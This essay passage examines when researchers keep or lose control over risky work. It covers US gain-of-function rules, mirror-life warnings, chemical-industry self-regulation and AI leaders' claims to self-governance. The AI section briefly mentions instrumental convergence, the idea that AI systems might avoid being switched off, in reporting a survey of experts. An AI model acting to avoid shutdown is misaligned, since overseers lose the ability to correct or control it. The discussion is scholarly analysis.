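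The institutional committee also consists mostly of insiders. The policy encourages institutions to add local residents but does not require it, whereas the boards that review experiments on people must include someone whose main concerns are nonscientific. The national review body will draw its members from a wider range of fields, including microbiology, medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, law enforcement, ethics and public health. That range suits a risk that depends on laboratory accidents and hospitals as well as on what a virus does in the body. But the members will all be officials or experts, with no seat reserved for the public, who would bear the risk.

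### Why the definition matters so much

The 2026 policy defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes, including making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible, harder to treat or able to infect new hosts. Creating mirror organisms, a hypothetical form of life, also counts. The outcomes closely match the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 rules, but those rules covered only 15 listed agents and required only review. The new policy covers any biological agent and imposes a ban. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

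A list is easy to apply but misses any danger that nobody has put on it. A test based on consequences can catch new dangers, but someone has to predict the consequences. An experiment falls under the ban only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system. If it could, its treatment depends on how likely one of the seven outcomes is:

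| How likely the outcome is | What happens to the project |
|---|---|
| The researchers seek it, or there is a "substantial risk" of it | The government may not fund it |
| Relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood" | The outside body reviews it |
| It is "technically possible, but highly unlikely" | It needs no outside review |

The policy gives no numbers for these categories. If an experiment has a 5 percent chance of making a virus more transmissible, one virologist could reasonably call the risk substantial, which means a ban, and another could call it non-trivial, which means a review. The policy also explains "non-trivial likelihood" by what people with relevant scientific expertise would expect, which leaves much of the classification to the scientists whose judgement the government wanted to check.

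It is also unclear how far a project's benefits can justify its risks. According to the policy, the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks, and nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". Yet a footnote to the definition adds that if research helps develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, people should weigh its potential benefit against the harm. A reviewer who thinks a vaccine project is worth the risk could therefore conclude that it isn't dangerous gain-of-function research at all. The seemingly technical classification would then contain a judgement about which risks are worth taking, much as the EPA's assumptions about cancer did.

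The 2024 policy had used "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" instead of "gain of function" because the older phrase was somewhat vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The executive order brought the older phrase back. The GAO's report shows how broadly such a phrase can be defined. Its auditors counted any research that gave a microorganism new traits, or removed or enhanced existing ones, in a way that could increase the risk of illness or death in people. They therefore included work on a vaccine that would spread by itself through African wildlife to protect the animals from Ebola, although the experiments did not make Ebola more likely to pass to people.

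Researchers usually prefer a narrow definition of dangerous research, because whatever it leaves out stays under their control. Officials who want to prevent a disaster have reason to prefer a wide one. Both can describe the choice as scientific, but it also depends on whether they think it worse to miss a dangerous experiment or to delay a useful one.

### What the agencies have done so far

Counting from July 20, 2026, the policy gave the agencies 90 days (until October 18) to set up the review body and 120 days (until November 17) to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have 180 days (until January 16, 2027) to set up their committees.

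In the meantime, 40 projects remain suspended, well over a year into a pause that was meant to last until the government had better rules. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that paused projects can move to the new procedure only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to keep monitoring for guidance. It listed no NIH guidance on the policy and no announcement of the review body. If the agencies have met their deadlines since then, they have not publicized it widely.

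The NIH is also rewriting the rules that grew out of Asilomar. In August it published a draft biosafety policy, *Request for Comment* (2026), which would replace the gene-splicing guidelines it first issued in 1976 with rules covering all biohazards. The comment period closed in October, and the draft is not yet in force.

### The Senate's alternative

A president can replace an executive policy at any time, as Trump did with the 2024 one. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that Rand Paul and Gary Peters introduced that March, would create a more permanent arrangement by setting up a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency. The president would appoint its nine members, including an executive director, five life scientists and two national security experts from outside the government. High-risk projects would need the board's approval to get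 federal money, whereas the review body in the 2026 policy only makes recommendations.

Life scientists would hold at least five of the new board's nine seats, so the bill would take the decision from the agencies that fund the research but leave it with scientists. Congress was stricter in 1974, when it barred researchers who experimented on people from holding a majority on its commission for human research. The comparison isn't exact, because a life scientist on the new board might be an ecologist who had never worked with a dangerous virus.

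The bill would also draw the boundary differently, defining gain-of-function research as an experiment that may make a "high-consequence pathogen" more transmissible or virulent. It names many such pathogens, including influenza A, Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes plague, and excludes ordinary seasonal influenza. It doesn't name the tuberculosis bacterium, which could still qualify if it were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably, or if a majority of the board voted to add it. Researchers would have a clearer idea of whether their work was covered than they do under the 2026 policy, and outsiders could see who had changed the boundary and when.

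The Senate's homeland security committee reported the bill without amendment on September 17, 2025. It is on the Senate calendar, so the full Senate can vote on it, but there is no sign that it has become law. In January 2026 the GAO still described it as proposed legislation, and the July policy created its own review body without mentioning the board.

Even if the bill passed, it would apply only to federally funded research. The 2026 policy goes a little further by requiring institutions that receive federal life-science money to report their privately funded gain-of-function work every year. It only urges other laboratories to follow similar procedures, and it states that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

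### The case for the policy and the case against it

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), the microbiologists' professional society, accepts outside oversight but thinks this policy reaches too far. ASM (2026) warned that shutting down research in the policy's broad categories "will impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. The society has an interest in the outcome because many of its members do this kind of work, but the suspended antibody projects give its worry some support.

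Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further, saying that the policy's purpose is "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The policy's text gives little support to this charge, since it explicitly allows the development of medical countermeasures. She also made a stronger, practical objection that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is often why they do it. The policy partly allows for this by letting them stop and report an unexpected result, but they may still lose funding if they fail to recognize one.

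Lipsitch's criticism is harder to attribute to self-interest, because he has spent more than a decade asking for tighter rules. He told Reardon that the ways agencies might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Agencies could read "substantial risk" so narrowly that they banned almost nothing, or so broadly that they stopped ordinary work on treatable infections. Until they publish their guidance, nobody outside the government can tell which is more likely.

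The government's main argument is that the old system was confusing and let funding agencies judge their own projects. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the HHS office for health emergencies, says the policy combines "multiple, complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard". It also argues that impartial review in public view will restore trust. According to 虎嗅网, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer grade their own homework.

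A single review body for the whole government is simpler than what came before, but the standard is hard to call clear because its probabilities are undefined. Bhattacharya is right that an agency can no longer approve a doubtful project without outside advice. However, the funding agencies set up the review body, help decide which projects it sees and make the final decision on each grant.

The GAO's findings support the complaint about secrecy. HHS agencies told other federal officials, but not the public, about the risks of some projects and the measures taken against those risks. Food and Drug Administration officials told the auditors that they didn't publish such information because no rule required it. The GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the results of risk reviews, the precautions taken and the number of higher-risk projects. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but it promised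 more openness once the new policy was in place.

The same report gives less support to a ban. The auditors found that HHS's procedures for assessing risk were generally consistent with US biosafety guidance. Seven of the eight experts they interviewed thought gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, and seven thought it could be dangerous. The experts split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Eight people chosen for their range of views can't settle the question, but if experts disagree this much about the benefits, it is hard to justify either a general ban or general permission on scientific grounds alone.

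The new review body must name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which would meet part of the GAO's request. But the policy does not require anyone to publish the negative statements or the reasons behind them, so the public will not be able to learn how many projects never reached the review body because investigators had judged them harmless.

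## What separates the claims that held from those that fell

In seven of the disputes described so far, researchers claimed that they should judge the risks of their work or set its limits. Some kept most of the control they wanted, and others lost it to outsiders.

| Field | What the researchers claimed | Who challenged them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| University science and Soviet spying, 1982 | Open research leaks little of military value, so universities should decide what to publish | Defense and intelligence officials | Held: a 1985 directive protected most unclassified research |
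| Gene-splicing in the United States, 1974–1980 | Biologists can write adequate safety rules | Science for the People and members of Congress | Held: the NIH adopted their rules and Congress passed no law |
| Gene-splicing in Cambridge, 1976–1977 | The NIH guidelines are strict enough | City councillors and some local biologists | Partly held: the work went ahead under extra local rules |
| Experiments on people, until 1974 | A conscientious doctor is the patient's best protection | Whistleblowers, journalists and Congress | Fell: Congress required review boards |
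| Particle colliders, 1999–2008 | Physicists can show that the machines are safe | Two litigants and a few physicists | Held: the machines ran, and no court ruled on their safety |
| Influenza research, 2011–2026 | Virologists and their funders can judge which experiments are worth the risk | Epidemiologists, biosecurity specialists and politicians | Fell in stages, ending in a ban on federal funding |
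| Harvard's SCoPEx balloon experiment, 2021–2024 | A harmless experiment need not answer for a whole technology | The Saami Council and environmental groups | Fell: the balloon never flew |

### Six possible explanations

Agreement among researchers doesn't explain when outsiders deferred to them. Particle physicists almost all thought their colliders were safe, and they kept control of the decision to run them. The biologists of the 1970s also kept control of their research, even though Watson wanted fewer restrictions and Beckwith wanted a longer moratorium. The doctors who reviewed the Tuskegee study in 1969 almost all agreed that it should continue, but it was still stopped.

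Researchers might also earn trust by giving something up before anyone forces them to. The gene-splicing moratorium fits this explanation well. The influenza researchers paused for a year and still lost control over their research, but they had already made the viruses, so their pause was a weaker sign of caution. The collider physicists are a clearer exception, because their claim held even though they gave up nothing.

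A funder that can enforce a field's rules seems to help the field keep governing itself. The NIH made the Asilomar rules binding by threatening to withhold grants. It had the same power over the American virologists it funded, but critics objected to its role because they didn't trust an agency to judge experiments it was paying for. A funder can probably protect a field's independence only while outsiders trust the funder.

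Identifiable victims defeated the doctors' claim, but a claim could also fail without them. Newspaper readers could picture the men in Macon County, whereas nobody could name a person hurt by a spliced gene. SCoPEx failed even though it had no victims and was unlikely to have any.

Credible rival experts weakened scientists' claim to self-governance most in the influenza dispute, where Lipsitch and Inglesby could go through Fouchier's calculation factor by factor. In Cambridge, the research went ahead even though Wald and King were as eminent as many of the biologists they opposed.

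Finally, powerful people may protect research that benefits them. The Academy panel of 1982 could tell legislators that American industry and the armed forces both depended on university science. SCoPEx had scientific supporters, but no industry or group of patients was waiting for its results. Medical research is the exception, because Congress regulated it even though almost everyone hopes to benefit from it. But Congress didn't stop it, so powerful supporters may protect research without protecting the researchers' control over it.

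### How little seven cases can prove

Each explanation fits only some cases. A pattern that fits a little better is that researchers tended to keep control when the argument stayed on a question they could answer with evidence, and to lose it when outsiders changed the question to who had agreed to the work. The influenza researchers lost on a factual question, but their evidence about accidents was poor.

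A pattern like this is easy to find after the fact. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and seven cases can show at most seven of them, so many rules would fit every case in the table. The cases are also famous because people fought over them, so the table leaves out fields that quietly adopted a sensible rule and fields that successfully hid a danger.

Winning the right to govern their own research doesn't show that scientists judged its risks correctly. The gene-splicing biologists won even though most of their fears proved exaggerated. The SCoPEx team lost, though its opponents hardly disputed its estimate of the physical danger. A field could also keep control of dangerous research and avoid disaster only by luck. An experiment with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year would have about a 90 percent chance of running for ten years without one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

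### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked for a ban on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, which some of them had hoped to pursue. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every molecule the other way round. Nobody has made one, and Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be trying. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the time needed at 10 to 30 years and the cost at about half a billion dollars.

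Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, because they recognize many invaders by the shape of their molecules. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. Some bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and a mirror version could do the same, so it might spread largely unchecked through soil, crops, animals and people. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species.

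The researchers closest to the work had not seen this danger on their own. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a February 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project for the National Science Foundation to fund. John Glass, a builder of synthetic cells who attended, recalls that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was there. Around the same time, the charity Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity risks, including this one. In 2022 Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists with the same hope, but none could reassure him.

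Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first thought the body could make antibodies against any shape. Then he realized that immune cells have to detect an invader before the body makes antibodies, and that detection depends on handedness too. Kate Adamala, who had shared a 2019 grant to explore the technology, also changed her mind. The insiders' warning therefore depended on knowledge from outside their specialty, as one would expect if no single group of practitioners knows everything relevant to a risk.

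Adamala and colleagues asked funders not to support the creation of mirror bacteria and called for new regulations and laws. They did not claim that their field should govern itself. Berg, by contrast, had fought legislation in the 1970s. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass call themselves "passionate defenders" of scientific freedom who were making a rare exception.

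Still, the limits they proposed suited them. They asked for no new restrictions on making mirror molecules and said that much research on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. By their own account, a method for building an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts would also work for a mirror one, once someone had the mirror parts. Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) report that in July 2026 Adamala's team announced simple synthetic cells that feed, grow and reproduce. Their stake in this research doesn't make the warning insincere, because ordinary synthetic cells have scientific value of their own and blocking the mirror parts might be enough to prevent mirror bacteria.

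The sharpest disagreement about where to draw the line concerns mirror-image versions of ribosomes, the structures in cells that assemble proteins. Adamala would stop short of building one, because she thinks the steps from a mirror ribosome to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is working to build one, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life*. Zhu wants mirror ribosomes because they could make useful drugs more efficiently, and insists on distinguishing "mirror-image molecular biology from mirror-image life". Gieryn would recognize this as boundary work, since each scientist defines dangerous research so that their own main work falls on the safe side.

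Other scientists doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms in Texas, says in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones. A presentation to the National Academies made the more specific objection that a mirror germ would probably be bad at causing disease, because the molecules that bacteria use to attack a host would no longer fit the host's molecules. Adamala and colleagues reply that a mirror bacterium might not need those molecules. Ordinary bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and healthy animals survive because their immune systems clear them. If the immune system failed to respond to a mirror bacterium, its growth inside the body might be enough to kill.

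Neither side can settle this by testing a mirror bacterium, because the warning is against making one. Experiments with mirror molecules could narrow the disagreement. Some of the doubt is about timing. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, quotes an expert who takes the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody has come close to making mirror life. That is a reason for less urgency, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone succeeded.

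Governments and funders mostly sided with the warning. UNESCO recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not pay for work leading to a mirror microbe. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but the footnote that adds them to the ban doesn't mention complete mirror genomes or sets of mirror proteins.

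### Stopping before there is much to lose

The case of mirror life suggests that scientists restrain their research more easily before careers and money depend on it. The historian Matthew Cobb draws this lesson in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), arguing that people should debate a technology before it becomes commercial. Cobb adds that Berg was horrified to learn of the gene-splicing patent application a few weeks before Asilomar. If the news had come out then, the scientists' restraint would have looked like an attempt to make money.

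A new field is also small enough for its members to reach an agreement. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale makes this point about 1975 in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025). *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post from the week of the warning, likewise describes mirror life as a minor subfield with little funding. Some of the people who want fewer limits have more to lose. Zhu has a laboratory working on the ribosome. Sven Klussmann, who says in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that "we should not restrict research too early", founded a pharmaceutical company. But they may also know more than others about the possible benefits.

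However, mirror life was easier to give up for other reasons too. The feared harm was extreme, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, so we can't tell how much of the restraint came from acting early. The SCoPEx researchers were also at an early stage, with no product to sell, but they did not volunteer to stop. They had less reason to, since their experiment was almost harmless.

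Acting early has a drawback too, because the evidence is weakest then. The biologists of 1974 restricted work that turned out to be much safer than they feared, and Ellington may prove right about mirror bacteria. Restraint that requires little sacrifice is also weak evidence of what a field will do later. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future drug company promising that its mirror organisms are safely contained and asking everyone to trust it.

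### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

The statistics on self-regulation are better for companies than for scientists. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favorable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent ten years earlier. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes covering pollution, accidents and dealings with neighbors. According to Jennifer Nash, who compared such codes, trade associations impose them only in industries that the public already distrusts.

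Every member of the association had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used reports that the government requires from factories on their releases of toxic chemicals, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996. Because some chemicals are much worse than others, King and Lenox weighted each one by how small a spill the law treats as an emergency:

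weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ pounds that count as an emergency)

The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then compared each facility's total with what they would expect from a facility of its size in its part of the industry, and measured how much the gap changed each year.

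Members were dirtier than similar firms to begin with, and they improved more slowly than nonmembers. The evidence for slower improvement is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, though that test relied only on firms that joined or left during the period. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The safest conclusion is that the program didn't speed up its members' improvement and may have slowed it.

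The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large improvement. An observer would have had to compare members with nonmembers to see that the program had little to do with it.

Later estimates of the program's effect on pollution are worse. Between 1988 and 2001, plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants. But the program seems to have prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that taking part prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 percent. When they matched participating plants with similar ones, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods show a benefit,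 but its size is uncertain.

A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while its neighbors breathe most of the pollution. Companies would then have good reason to follow a code's advice on preventing explosions, but less reason to spend money on cleaning their neighbors' air.

King and Lenox thought self-regulation might need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to judge it. They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own safety institute, which had a much better reputation. The institute could pass its findings to the government's regulator, which once ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry moved toward outside oversight. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said the industry had replaced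 the old codes and added a security program with outside verification. From 2005, members had to obtain outside certification.

Two studies covering 1996 to 2010 found that third-party certification had no discernible average effect on emissions or accidents. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) examined emissions at 821 plants. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) examined accidents at 1,136 facilities. Andrew King still lists outside checks as a feature of many successful programs in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, along with a threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners. The studies' findings are compatible with his view if outside checks accomplish little without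 someone who can punish a bad result.

### From chemical companies to laboratories

Research communities share some of the chemical industry's problems. An accident at one laboratory can damage a whole field's reputation, so every researcher gains when the others are careful but has some reason to leave the precautions to them. A careless laboratory can also sign a code of conduct and benefit from the other signatories' good reputations.

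The results on accidents and pollution suggest that scientists who govern their own research might be better at protecting themselves than at limiting the danger to everyone else. A virologist who handles samples carelessly may be the first to fall ill, which is a strong reason to follow a safety code. The people who would die in a pandemic that started in the lab are more like the neighbors of a polluting factory.

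But scientists, unlike chemical companies, compete more for discoveries and reputation than for sales, and many depend on a few public funders that can cut off their money. American competition law limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a shared code. Self-governance backed by a funder, as with gene-splicing, could therefore do better than Responsible Care did in the 1990s. Laboratories are harder to check, however. King and Lenox could do their study only because the law made factories report their emissions every year, whether or not they belonged to the program. Without similar reports from biological laboratories, nobody can yet make the same comparison for virology.

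## How AI researchers and companies make the claim

Gene-splicing researchers and virologists depended on grants that public agencies could cut off. The leading AI companies fund their own research, so no agency has that power over them, and they have set many of their own limits. Their leaders have defended this in different ways, most boldly early on.

In an interview broadcast on NBC's *Meet the Press* on May 14, 2023, Eric Schmidt, who had run Google for a decade, said, "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible" (Fortune, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave regulation of AI*, 2023). He also said, "There's no one in the government who could get it right" (quoted in Futurism). Schmidt wanted the companies to define "reasonable boundaries" through an agreement among the key players, because he thought governments always make early rules too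 restrictive.

Schmidt's remarks contain most of the argument for self-governance: that outsiders lack the knowledge, that companies will restrain themselves, and that outside control does harm. But he didn't explain why the people who know what is possible should also judge what is reasonable. An engineer may know best whether a chatbot could replace a call center's staff, but that knowledge doesn't determine how many lost jobs a country should accept. Schmidt had also chaired a federal commission on AI and national security, which was a way for the government to learn from industry.

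He soon changed his emphasis. In October 2023, the Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* reported his view that governments would need to lead on regulation, though they would struggle to anticipate every misuse.

### What different insiders claim now

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a weaker claim for his industry than Schmidt did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI companies must make their models more capable at a slower rate, so that work on the risks can keep up. In November he proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five, including outside testing, a speed limit to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and evaluators inside the companies with much the same access as employees.

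Unlike Berg, who fought legislation on gene-splicing in the 1970s, Amodei asks for legislation on AI. But he also makes a self-governance claim. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", which leaves Anthropic to decide both whether the danger has become too great and whether to act on it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race could benefit the leading company, but that company could also lose the most from it. Anthropic's position is therefore a reason to examine Amodei's proposal closely, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong.

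Safety researchers outside the companies often want much more government control. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He doubts that anyone will know within a year or two how to make smarter-than-human AI share human aims. Lifland claims expertise about the danger but wants governments to set the limits.

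Academic researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI, mostly argue about who is competent to discuss the risks. They say less about who should control the companies, and few of them could set limits on a frontier model themselves because they don't have the money to build one.

### Speaking for all of society's risks

Gieryn's first purpose, expansion, fits AI researchers who speak about every effect AI might have on society. In May 2023 many of the field's best-known scientists signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Computer scientists know how the systems work, but whether AI could kill everyone also depends on how armies would use it, how hard it is to make a biological weapon and how governments would react. Amodei's essays likewise cover bioterrorism, jobs and the rivalry with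 authoritarian states.

Tyndall wanted authority over subjects where churchmen and engineers already had it, but no profession had a settled claim to authority over the overall risk from AI. Someone therefore had to start the discussion, and the people building the systems were well placed to notice a danger early.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how a group of researchers concerned with catastrophic risks gained influence over AI safety. Many of the group's ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to determine how to do the most good. Ahmed's team examined the group's online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and blend moral convictions with claims to knowledge. As members take jobs in companies, universities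 and policy organizations, politicians hear similar views from several sources that appear to be separate.

By Goldman's reasoning, safety researchers' agreement then adds less evidence than it seems to. However, Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out rival communities, such as AI ethics researchers, who emphasize harms that are already happening. Their study therefore can't show that safety researchers are more closed than anyone else.

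There is better evidence that technical researchers undervalue some of the knowledge they need. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. The technical researchers tended to value research with human subjects less and worked with other disciplines less often. Yet many feared harms, such as manipulation or emotional dependence, happen to people and are hard to measure by testing a model alone.

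Bo and colleagues give an example from research on AI systems that explain their answers. Computer scientists who understood these systems assumed that explanations would help people use them well, but others ran experiments and found that explanations could lead people to trust the systems too much and make worse decisions. Bo's team recruited mainly through one conference, and the people who agreed to interviews were probably more interested in human research than most, so the size of the divide is uncertain.

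### Who counts as an AI expert

Monopolization, Gieryn's second purpose of boundary work, appears in a quarrel between machine learning researchers and safety researchers. Each side tends to think the other lacks the relevant knowledge.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how academics long dismissed safety research. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says most considered it "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers from the safety community rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences.

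Safety researchers also draw boundaries. Their online venue, the Alignment Forum, admits authors who have earned the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working professionally on the subject isn't enough to be admitted. When Krueger asked safety researchers why they didn't publish in ordinary venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

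In January, Amodei (2026) drew a line between people who worry about AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He contrasted those who think about the risks in an "analytic and sober way" with those given to "doomerism", which he called quasi-religious. He said some of the least sensible people had become prominent in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Tyndall used churchmen as a foil for science in much the same way. Amodei may be right about some of the people he had in mind, but the label doesn't show which of their arguments are bad. The contrast also puts Amodei, a company chief executive, among the sober thinkers and makes it easy to put people who want to stop his company's work in the other group.

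#### A survey of what the experts know

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to measure the gap in knowledge. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied, about two-thirds of them academics. The respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a short article.

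People are most likely to repeat the result about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Field's summary gives 21 percent as the share of experts who "had heard of" it, but his detailed results show that 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, and the other 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name, so at least 37 percent had heard of it.

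Even by the corrected figure, many AI experts apparently don't know a central argument about the danger. But 43 percent were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning. Researchers often work on one part of their field and forget or never learn the vocabulary of the rest.

Field thinks that some skepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Of the respondents who knew a lot about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. The pattern is weaker elsewhere. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

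Worrying about AI could also lead people to read about its dangers, rather than the other way around. When Field gave respondents an article to read, their opinions hardly changed. A single short article is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics would change their minds if they knew more. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship that also funded the survey.

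Knowing a field's vocabulary doesn't show that its claims are true, either. Combe knew the terms of phrenology better than most of the anatomists who rejected it. Safety research has much better arguments than phrenology had, but people have to assess those arguments directly.

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning who puts it below 1 percent. Both are insiders by any ordinary definition, so a legislator told to defer to insiders would still have to choose between them.

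#### Evidence that safety researchers check each other

Academic critics could say that safety researchers too rarely test their own claims. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the engineer Keivan Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of alignment papers that cite one could be as high as 28 percent. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations, which suggests the field is not uncritical.

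Navaie thinks safety claims need stricter checks than ordinary machine learning does. A program that sorts photographs correctly 99.9 percent of the time is a success, but a safety measure with the same failure rate may be useless if a failure would be catastrophic. On this view, building capable systems and showing that they won't cause a catastrophe take different skills. That supports safety researchers' claim to separate expertise, but the lack of independent checks makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much of that expertise the researchers have.

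#### What the name "AI safety" includes

How AI safety is defined also affects who gets invited to advise governments. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that safety researchers often treat catastrophic risks from future systems as the core of their subject, and bias, privacy and misinformation as peripheral. They propose that any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI should count as AI safety, which would make a specialist on biased hiring software a safety expert too.

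Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of 383 papers, mostly from peer-reviewed venues. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, not extinction. However, the reviewers searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so they were bound to find many papers of that kind. They also left out online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place.

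The wider definition is also boundary work, and it brings much of philosophy into the field. A good argument for it is that faulty software harms the person it denies a job, whether or not anyone calls that a safety failure. But working in a broadly defined field doesn't make a specialist competent on every risk it covers. An expert on hiring software may know nothing about whether a model could help make a virus, just as a molecular biologist may know little about epidemics.

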